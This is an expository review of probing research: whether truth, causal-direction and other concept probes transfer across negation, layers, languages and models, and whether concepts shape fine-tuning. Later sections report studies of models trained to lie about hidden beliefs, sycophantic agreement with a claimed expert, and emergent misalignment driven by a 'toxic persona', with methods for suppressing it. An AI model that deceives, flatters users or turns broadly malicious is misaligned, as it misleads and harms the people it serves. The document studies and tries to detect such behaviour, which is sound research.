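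A probe's success in a new setting does not prove that the concept carries over, and its failure does not prove the opposite. Customers and patients may both write "immediately", so a probe that detects only this word would work on both groups' messages. A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose it gives urgent English complaints a score of 2 and other English complaints −2, and labels anything above 0 urgent. If German text raises every score by 5, the scores become 7 and 3, and the probe labels every German complaint urgent. Its accuracy is then no better than guessing, although it still scores every urgent complaint above every other complaint (an AUROC of 1). Many studies therefore report AUROC or first subtract each dataset's average activation. A probe may also fail because the network has not computed whether the text is urgent in the new setting, which leaves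 the probe nothing to detect.

### Truth and the word "not"

Much of this research concerns truth, partly because a direction for truth might reveal when a model is lying. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple true and false statements about where cities are, which of two numbers is larger, and what Spanish words mean. In the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. The two sets have almost no words in common, so shared vocabulary alone can't explain this accuracy.

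The models' activations contain information about truth beyond how probable a statement is. True statements are usually more probable, so the probes might have detected probability instead, but adding "not" reverses the relationship between truth and probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-weight model rates France the most probable country. The correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.95 for the Spanish statements and −0.89 for their negations. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely words in text that stated no facts. These probes worked on the Spanish statements but did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable.

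They also tested whether a direction found in one set of statements changes the model's judgements in another. They added the direction to the activations while the model labelled Spanish statements true or false, and scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference between true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, scored 0.85. The direction from an ordinary probe trained on the same statements scored 0.33. However, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. Truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish statements, so this experiment can't show which the model responded to.

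In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested a truth probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on affirmative statements, and found that it failed when they inserted "not". They concluded that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth only in statements like its training data. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the training set helped, but this didn't settle whether the model has one direction for truth or several narrower ones.

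Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions:

activation ≈ topic average + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, reverses when the statement contains "not". True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If a probe uses the mean difference for affirmative statements, the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

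(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

A truth probe trained on affirmative statements carries over to negated ones if the general truth direction, t_G, is longer than t_P, the direction that reverses under negation. If both have the same length, the probe performs at chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it tends to classify true negated statements as false. A probe can therefore fail completely on negated statements even though a general truth direction exists.

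Bürger and colleagues estimated two directions from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. One, a general truth direction, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, whether or not the statements contained "not". A classifier built on it was 94% accurate on topics left out of its training. It also correctly classified 94% of 104 clear-cut replies from role-plays, such as an estate agent's answer about a house with hidden termites, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. However, the replies came from only 26 scenarios, and one of the researchers labelled them as lies or truths himself.

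### How the direction for truth changes with depth and difficulty

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the negation test at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. But from layer 4 to layer 10, it labeled nearly every true negated statement false and nearly every false one true. In the middle layers, it worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

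This is what the two-direction formula predicts if t_P starts out longer than t_G. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and t_G dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. A researcher who tested only layer 8 could have concluded that the model has no general direction for truth, and one who tested only a later layer could have missed the problem with negation.

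Transfer also depended on difficulty. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, even though the two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except that they can be true or false. But a probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the representations did contain information about truth that the first probe did not detect.

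*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives a more favourable picture, reporting that truth probes generalise to a high degree. Poulis and colleagues point out that its results were strong for simple logical changes to a statement but weaker for broad sets of exam and trivia questions, and they suggest that difficulty explains the difference. Their own experiments can't fully separate difficulty from other causes, since the harder statements were also longer. Poulis and colleagues also didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions.

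### One direction for truth or many

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind generally worked well on the others, but they failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

In one setting, the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In another, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. Under that labelling, a probe for literal truth would have scored close to 0, and a probe for honesty close to 1. A score near 0.5 fits neither, so it isn't clear what the probes were measuring.

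A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't rule them out. They are right about failed transfer, but the joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a general concept of truth. If three kinds of truth each had their own direction, perpendicular to the others, a probe that added up the three directions would work on all three kinds, even though they had nothing in common.

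Testing the joint probe on a kind of truth left out of its training would be more informative. A 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues, cited by Ying and colleagues, did something similar. Probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets carried over well to new tasks.

Steering experiments raise further doubt about whether the model uses the general direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing activations along most of the dataset-specific directions made the model favour correct answers more, while pushing along the general direction made it favour them less. The effects were small, and all the test questions were factual, which favours directions learned from facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may only be a sum of narrower directions that the model actually uses.

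Comparing the probes' weights may look like an easier way to settle the question, but it can mislead. Suppose a network has two units and only the first varies between texts. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet they rank every text identically. Ying and colleagues therefore used a measure that takes into account how the test activations vary:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B)]

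Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. If probe B was trained on the same kind of text and is nearly perfect, a probe that agrees with it must also do well. The measure is still useful because it shows that probes with perpendicular weights can give correlated scores. Poulis and colleagues found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before simple statements made the new probe directions almost perpendicular to the old ones. That alone doesn't show that the model represented truth differently, but they also found that the old probes worked much worse on the new prompts at some layers.

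### Lies that nobody asked for

Most tests of lie detectors use models prompted to lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. Across 31 models prompted to lie, four detectors, two of them activation probes, tended to do better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on the model's output probabilities.

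A prompt that gives a model a reason to lie may leave traces that a probe can detect, even if the probe has not found anything like a belief. Training a model to lie removes the prompt but also changes the activations, so the probes may have failed because those traces were missing or because the activations had changed. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because Cooney had used the same written reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs.

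### Causal direction

A probe for truth can exploit what a model already knows about cities or Spanish. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied a concept that depends more on the text itself: which of two things causes the other. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's activations for 160 questions from CLadder, a set of short stories about causes. All the stories agreed with common sense, and half the questions asked about the causal link in reverse. They then applied the probe to CounterBench, which uses nonsense words as names, so knowledge of the world can't help. Its "adjacent" questions involve direct causes, while its "transitive" questions involve causes that act through something else.

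| Accuracy on | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, held-out questions | 0.500 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| CounterBench, adjacent | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.650 | 0.594 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.725 |
| CounterBench, transitive | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.700 | 0.575 | 0.606 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.850 |

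Probes for causal direction scored about as well at layer 4 as at layer 24 on CLadder. On CounterBench, they stayed fairly close to chance up to layer 16, with a modest bump at layer 8, and improved sharply after that. Ding and Zhang suggest that earlier layers tie the direction to the particular things in a story, while later ones represent it more abstractly. They chose layer 24 based on these same results, so its scores are somewhat optimistic, but that can't explain the whole rise because probes at layers 20 and 28 also did well. More seriously, the label partly depends on the format of the question, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, so the probe may have learned to compare the order of names in the question and the story.

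The study's title refers to a gap between the answers that probes recover from a model and the answers the model gives. In some CLadder stories the evidence contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, probes recovered the answer that the story supports at least 97% of the time in every model in the main comparison. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35–53% of the time. Probes trained on arbitrary labels scored 64–69%, so recognising particular cause-effect pairs could explain part of the probes' success, but not all.

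The answer format accounts for much of the gap. Qwen2.5 7B gave the answer supported by the story only 26% of the time when asked a yes-or-no question about whether one thing caused the other, but 99% of the time when choosing between two arrows labelled A and B. So the model could express the causal direction, but the yes-or-no question usually didn't elicit it.

A probe can also fail to transfer even when the model has the relevant knowledge. In one test, Ding and Zhang left two kinds of story out of the probe's training. On one kind, the probe was right in only 2 of 24 cases, while the model answered all 24 correctly.

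### Essay quality

Automatic essay scoring needs this kind of transfer because teachers keep setting new topics. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used student essays on eight topics, which people had marked for overall quality and for traits such as organisation. They trained linear probes on seven topics and tested them on the eighth. Each probe used the output of a single attention head, so for Llama 2 7B they trained 1,024 probes per test.

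Chi and colleagues measured agreement with the human marks on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Qwen3 8B, the best heads averaged 0.654 over the eight topics, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier system built for the task. But Chi and colleagues chose the best head by its score on the test essays, so someone marking essays on a new topic wouldn't know which head to use. They say the comparison doesn't show an improvement over earlier systems.

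The result still suggests that some signs of quality carry over between topics, though they may be as simple as length. Longer essays usually get higher marks on any topic, so a probe that partly measured length would carry over too. The choice of training topics also mattered. In Llama 2 7B, leaving out the essays on one topic improved the score for spelling and grammar on another by 23%.

### From one language to another

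Translation changes nearly all the words while keeping the meaning, so it is a good test of whether a probe relies on particular words. Bürger and colleagues used German translations of 50 statements on each of six topics, along with their negations. Their classifier, trained only on English, was just a few percentage points less accurate on the German versions. Chemical symbols and names such as "Paris" stay the same in German, so the translations still shared some text with the English statements.

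Ding and Zhang got a weaker result with one Chinese and four English phrasings of the same causal questions. A probe trained on the original English phrasing scored 69% on the Chinese one. But some probes trained on one English phrasing scored only 50% on another, so wording mattered at least as much as language. They ran this test at layer 16, where the probe for causal direction also failed to carry over to CounterBench, and might have got better results at layer 24.

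In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked directly for features shared between languages by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They used learned features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers, and the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

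Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues, also in 2025, studied grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. They trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B and found features that responded to the same concept in many languages. When they removed only these multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers for the concepts fell to near chance across the languages. They also used the features to change the grammar of the models' translations. The changed translations are stronger evidence that the models use these features, since removing the features a classifier depends on is bound to harm the classifier whether or not the model uses them.

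It is harder to show that shared features cause a task learned in one language to transfer to another. A correlation would not be enough, because languages with plenty of training text probably have more shared features and better results on most tasks anyway. In 2021, Benjamin Muller and colleagues instead reset some layers of a multilingual version of BERT to random weights before fine-tuning it on a task in one language. Resetting lower layers seriously damaged transfer to other languages, while resetting upper layers had little effect. This fits the idea that the lower layers turn different languages into a common form that can be used for the task. But resetting a layer destroys everything in it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared concepts.

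Layers trained on a single language can work for another, so this kind of transfer doesn't require training on several languages together. In 2020, Mikel Artetxe and colleagues pretrained a transformer on one language, froze its layers, and trained only new word embeddings for a second language. They then fine-tuned the layers on a task in the first language and swapped in the new embeddings. The model was competitive with multilingual BERT on the second language. Fitting the new embeddings to the layers required a large amount of text, however.

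### From one network to another

Applying network A's probe to network B takes a linear map from B's activations to A's. Researchers can fit one by running the same texts through both networks and minimising

sum over the texts of ‖h(A) − N h(B) − b‖²

If both networks have 4,096 numbers per token, N contains almost 17 million weights. With up to 4,097 texts, such a map can usually fit the activations perfectly, even if one network's activations are random numbers. Only the error on new texts is informative, and even that can be low just because both networks' activations encode the word just read, as an untrained network's also do.

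*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies of brain scans. Most of them fit a linear map from a model's activations to a person's brain activity in response to the same text, sound or images. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better, but when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues still think the evidence as a whole favours some structure common to models and brains, partly because other studies found a match that word-level information and prediction accuracy couldn't explain.

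A map that works on new texts is also weaker evidence about a particular concept than it seems. If A's probe has weights w, the combined weights on B are w · N. Least squares fits every weighted sum of A's activations as well as if that sum were the only target, so w · N is exactly what one would get by training a new linear regression probe on B to predict the scores that A's probe gives to the fitting texts.

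Sadeghi and Becker carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment between models using maps fitted on neutral text, without labels for either concept. This rules out the simplest way the fitting data could supply the answer. But if a map is fitted by least squares, the original model's probe scores still act as labels, and the new probe can learn the concept only if the fitting texts vary in it. Success then shows that the concept is linearly readable in both models, but not that both arrange their activations in the same way. A map that can only rotate the activations is a stricter test because it preserves all distances and angles.

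Besides probes, researchers have carried over steering directions and image representations. In 2025, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues used learned maps to move steering directions between models, including a direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a frozen image network to a frozen language model through a single linear map trained on captioned images, and the language model could then describe pictures. An image network never trained on language was as good as one trained on captions at conveying properties such as an animal's size, but worse at conveying the kind of animal. Training the map on captions did not close that gap, which suggests that much of the information came from the image networks themselves.

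### Whether networks converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, whatever their architecture or type of training data. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis. It resembles Wentworth's prediction that different networks should learn many of the same natural abstractions. If the hypothesis is right, concepts should become easier to transfer from one network to another as models improve.

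Huh and colleagues avoided the problem of fitting data by checking whether two networks place the same items close together, which requires no fitted map. For example, if three of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a harbour in an image network have captions that are also among the ten nearest to the harbour's caption in a language model, the score for that item is 0.3. Better language models agreed more with image networks. The highest average score was about 0.16 out of 1, which is well above chance but means that, on average, most of an item's neighbours differed.

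Bürger and colleagues cite their results on truth as further support, since the same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. They estimated the directions separately in each model, so the results show that the models have a similar structure for truth but don't test whether a direction from one model works in another. The models probably also learned from much of the same web text, which could explain the similar structure as easily as the world that text describes.

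## Whether changing a concept changes what fine-tuning transfers

Suppose the engineer suspects that her model learns to sort complaints by urgency so quickly because it already has the concept of a deadline. She could erase that concept, fine-tune the network on complaints as before, and see whether it learns more slowly. If the intact network needs 200 examples to reach 85% accuracy and the edited one needs 2,000, the concept seems to matter. But erasing anything from a network does some damage, so she also has to erase something unrelated of the same size from another copy. If that copy needs 1,800 examples, most of the slowdown came from the damage rather than from losing the concept of a deadline.

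Changing a concept while keeping the task the same tests a model's dependence on that concept more directly than a probe does. A gentler version of the test makes the concept easier or harder for the network to use, without removing it. Researchers first tried to predict from probes what a fine-tuned model would rely on, and later began to block concepts during fine-tuning.

### A true cue and a misleading one

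*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, BERT judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes could identify who did what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy. About 10% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap also had a different label, which gave some evidence against relying on word overlap.

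They hypothesized that which cue a fine-tuned model uses depends on how extractable the true cue is compared with the misleading one, and on how many training examples contradict the misleading one. They tested this by generating sentences from templates and fine-tuning models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The first and last sentences in the table are theirs, and the middle one is an invented example of the same kind.

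| Sentence | True cue: verb agrees with subject | Misleading cue: noun before verb is singular | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman | No | No | No |
| The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman | No | Yes | No |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of sentence, both cues predict the label perfectly. The third kind shows which cue is right. Lovering and colleagues began with 2,000 sentences, split evenly between the first two kinds, and introduced the third kind at rates from 0% to 50%. At 1%, only about 20 sentences contradict the misleading cue.

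They then found the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect, and compared it with

relative extractability = L(misleading cue) / L(true cue)

where L is the number of bits needed to send the labels for a cue, as in Voita and Titov's online coding. A short message means an easy cue. If the misleading cue takes 300 bits and the true one 600, the ratio is 0.5, and the true cue is harder to learn.

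Across 20 pairs of cues, models needed less evidence against the misleading cue when the true cue was easier to detect relative to it. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 (a transformer that turns one text into another) and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the true cue was the easier one, models used it even if no training sentence contradicted the misleading cue. BERT and T5 could learn every true cue almost perfectly when it had no competitor. So a network may be able to learn about deadlines from the complaints and still not do so, if exclamation marks are easier to detect and predict urgency nearly as well.

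Lovering and colleagues measured extractability without freezing any of the network's weights, which makes the correlation less surprising. The correlation is between how quickly the network learns each cue separately during fine-tuning and which cue it learns when the two compete. The 20 pairs came from only three grammatical constructions, so they are not 20 independent tests. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

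This bias towards easy cues can arise without pretraining. Lovering and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch to classify lists of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the misleading cue. When the true cue was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the lists contradicted the misleading cue, but when the true cue was that the first and last numbers matched, it still made errors even with a large share of such lists. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which image networks similarly favoured one of two equally predictive features, usually the one that was easier to decode with a linear classifier before training.

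If the same bias applies to fine-tuning, pretraining can influence what a network learns later by changing which cues are easy to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained with rewards for good outputs, using pairs of cues for sentiment and toxicity.

### Predicting fine-tuning scores from probes

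In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tested whether probes can predict which of several models will do best after fine-tuning. They started with five pretrained 12-layer models, including RoBERTa, and made 20 worse versions by training four of them further on scrambled Wikipedia text. They probed all 25 models for seven properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is singular. They also fine-tuned each model on six tasks, such as judging sentiment, and fitted a linear regression to predict a model's fine-tuned accuracy from its probe scores.

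Zhu and colleagues searched for the three probe scores that reduced prediction error the most compared with random numbers, and found reductions of 42–81%. Three scores can be chosen from seven properties and 12 layers in 95,284 ways, so with only 25 models, such a search will find combinations that fit partly by luck. A fair comparison would run the same search on the random numbers, but the baseline as they define it doesn't include one.

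They also predicted accuracy from one property at a time, using its scores at all 12 layers. Averaged over the six tasks, the error was 38–43% smaller than with random numbers. These predictions may still be little or no better than always guessing the average accuracy. Each regression was fitted to about 20 models and tested on the other five, and 12 inputs are far too many for 20 models. By a standard formula for normally distributed data, 12 random inputs make the error about 70% larger than the error from always guessing the average, so a reduction of about 42% would only match that guess.

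The three-score predictions do better than this, but they probably don't show which concepts a task needs. For sentiment, the best three-score prediction used probes for whether the subject is singular, whether two words have been swapped, and whether two clauses are in the wrong order, none of which has much to do with whether a reviewer liked a film. The scores probably reflect a model's general quality, and training on scrambled text would lower both that quality and the model's fine-tuned accuracy.

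### How fine-tuning changes probe scores

Fine-tuning can change a probe's score for reasons unrelated to what the task needs, so probing the fine-tuned network instead isn't necessarily a better way to find out what it relies on. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three models to judge either grammar or sentiment, and used linear probes to detect swapped words before and after fine-tuning.

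In the upper half of RoBERTa, fine-tuning on grammar raised the accuracy of a probe for word order by 5.4 points, and fine-tuning on sentiment lowered it by 7.2. These probes used only the first token, which is also the output model's input, so the changes don't show whether the network as a whole gained or lost information about word order. When Mosbach and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens, the gain from grammar shrank to 1.7 points. Even after fine-tuning, probes on the first token were not significantly more accurate than probes on the averaged activations had been before it. Fine-tuning may therefore have done little more than move existing information to the token where the output model could use it.

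The size of these changes depends heavily on how long fine-tuning lasts. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT on whole datasets and on small samples from them. Before fine-tuning, a probe on the last layer detected swapped words with 83.2% accuracy. The table shows the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

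| Fine-tuning task (full size) | All examples | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? (364,000) | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (393,000) | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |
| Is a review favourable? (67,000) | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (8,500) | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |

For the two largest datasets, Mehrafarin and colleagues also trained on the small samples for as many steps as on the full data. The probe scores were then within 3 points of each other at every layer they tested, so the scores depend on the number of weight updates and hardly at all on the variety of the examples.

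After training on all 364,000 question pairs, BERT was right about 91% of the time, while the accuracy of the probe for swapped words had fallen almost to chance. BERT could still have used word order for the task in its lower layers and dropped the information once it was no longer needed, since the probe's accuracy fell by only 12.6 points at layer 7 and not at all at layer 2.

The columns for small samples are more relevant to the engineer. If 1,000 examples change the last layer by only 3 to 5 points on this measure, a network fine-tuned on 200 complaints probably relies largely on features it already had. This evidence is still indirect and doesn't identify any of those features.

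### Personas and the spread of bad advice

The clearest evidence that a concept influences the outcome of fine-tuning comes from AI safety research. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

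In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of broad misalignment in the model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in domains such as health, law and car maintenance, and other copies on correct answers to the same questions. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment. The team then applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary items to the middle layer and compared the items' average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning.

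The researchers steered the model with each of the 1,000 items selected for their growth, limiting the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. They kept the ten items that controlled misalignment best. In ordinary text, the most effective one was active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. Several of the other items concerned sarcasm.

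Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a network to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to fit the training examples, but that character also does other bad things. They also found that reinforcement learning could cause the same effect in a different model, o3-mini. This supports their explanation because a reward is a single number per answer, which seems too little information to build a malicious character from nothing. This is the earlier argument from few examples, applied to a harmful concept.

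The toxic persona also grew stronger when 5% of the fine-tuning answers were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. However, Wang and colleagues found that different datasets strengthened different mixtures of items, and no item alone reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports the general picture in several other models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions grew in every model, while features for refusal and empathy shrank. But most of the features that changed a lot had no apparent connection with misalignment. Many concerned the layout of a conversation or particular tokens.

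Wang and colleagues steered models before or after fine-tuning, but not during it. Their results show that the persona controls this behaviour and that fine-tuning strengthened it. They do not show whether fine-tuning would have produced the same behaviour in another way if the persona had been unavailable.

### Blocking a persona during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, addressed that question by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. They first used a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 to find a small set of features that could both cause and repair misalignment. A frozen copy of the original model then processed the same training text as the model they were fine-tuning. For features that misalignment strengthens, the loss was

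loss = fine-tuning loss + λ · average of Σ max(0, f(tuned) − f(original))²

where f is a feature's strength and the sum runs over the chosen features. If a feature has strength 0.2 in the original model, raising it to 0.5 adds 0.09 to the sum, while lowering it to 0.1 adds nothing. For features that misalignment weakens, the subtraction is the other way round.

Each training task was to give bad advice in one domain, such as finance, or to write insecure code. Blocking the features reduced misalignment on unrelated questions by 93%, averaged over six tasks. Performance on the training task fell by only about 4% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The features came from the finance experiments alone, so they also mattered for the other tasks.

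This is strong evidence that the persona features influence how broadly the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. It also suggests that learning the narrow task doesn't depend on them. The models learned to give bad advice almost as well when a penalty made these features hard to strengthen, so learning the task required little or no growth in them. But the penalty left the features at their original strength, which may have been enough to learn the task.

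The block also failed when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued fine-tuning for much longer. Misalignment came back, and their tests suggest that other features or layers had started to produce it. Blocking one set of features therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept will stay absent for the rest of training.

### Removing the persona altogether

A more drastic experiment removes the persona from the activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5 14B read each answer in a set twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The answer's words were identical both times, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The main directions of this difference largely overlapped across four unrelated domains.

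Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from the residual stream at every step. None of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the figure at 27.5%, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. However, a random subspace probably contains much less of the activations' variation than the persona directions do, and Nadaf had no control that matched the amount of variation removed.

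The model also stopped giving bad advice in the trained domain, and its score for following the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This is only weak evidence that learning fails without a concept, because the task was to be a reckless adviser and the experiment had removed the difference between reckless and careful speakers. The concept and the answer were nearly the same thing, so the failure follows almost by definition. Nadaf also measured both results on the same scale of alignment, so they are not independent.

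The timing of the removal made a large difference. Removing the directions after the model had learned the bad advice reduced misalignment by only 36%. The persona seems to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards, although removal after training may simply be a weaker intervention.

These results come from one model, but Nadaf cites experiments by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that support the main finding. Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction during fine-tuning in models of two other sizes, with random controls, and misalignment fell in both. But in a similar experiment, they pushed the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona throughout fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it. They ran this comparison only once per condition.

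Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the optimiser compensates for the push, so weakening a concept during training can end up strengthening it. Suppose a persona strength of 2 fits the training examples best, and the experimenter subtracts 3 at every step. The network can still fit the examples by raising the strength to 5, and the strength will still be 5 when the subtraction stops. Removing the direction instead sets its strength to zero whatever the network does, so compensating along that direction brings no benefit.

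### Blocking concepts in hospital notes

Researchers have also removed concepts they regard as distractions. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues removed dictionary features during fine-tuning to prevent unintended generalisation, such as gender bias. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) applied the same idea to a model that had to predict from 49,832 hospital discharge notes whether each patient would die within 30 days. Such a model can learn from a note's template or section headings, which may reflect the hospital's habits more than the patient's condition.

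Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a medical language model and had another language model label each feature as clinically relevant or as an artefact of how people write notes. During fine-tuning, they subtracted only the artefact features from that layer's activations. This improved predictions compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

The improvement suggests that the ordinarily fine-tuned model had relied on the artefacts to some extent, and that this made its predictions worse. It doesn't show whether the model needed the clinically relevant features, because those were not removed.

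Other experiments could still copy how Mu and Chen froze all the layers up to the one they edited and trained only the layers above it. The trainable layers therefore received only edited activations, and the network couldn't rebuild a blocked feature in the lower layers. It could still recover the feature from related information that the edit didn't remove.

### The missing experiment

These studies show that some concepts influence what a network learns when its training examples are consistent with several generalizations. Testing the stronger claim that transfer depends on shared concepts would require measuring how many examples a network needs with and without a concept. None of the experiments described here does this, but most of what such a test requires already exists.

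The concept has to be different from the answer, and ideally uncorrelated with it. Deadlines are a poor choice for the urgency task because urgent complaints often mention them. Erasing deadlines would erase part of the answer, so the network would learn the task less well even if the intact network had never used deadlines. Sincerity in the toy example's film reviews is a better choice. A reviewer's real opinion depends on wording and sincerity together, but if the four kinds of review are equally common, sincerity alone doesn't predict it. Erasing sincerity therefore can't remove the answer by accident, but the task is impossible for a network that can't tell sincere praise from ironic praise.

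A language model may also encode the reviewer's opinion directly, having computed it in an earlier layer. The experimenter should therefore erase sincerity from the first layer where probes can detect it and from every later layer. The erasure has to stay in place during fine-tuning and testing, and it needs refitting as the weights change, because the network may start to represent sincerity along new directions, as the return of misalignment in Llama suggests. At the end, the experimenter should train new probes, including non-linear ones, to check that sincerity is still undetectable.

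A second version would erase sincerity once and then let the network relearn it. If the network fails only when relearning is blocked, the task requires the concept, but fine-tuning can supply it. If the network can relearn the concept but still fails until it has seen thousands of reviews, a few examples can't teach the concept, and pretraining has to.

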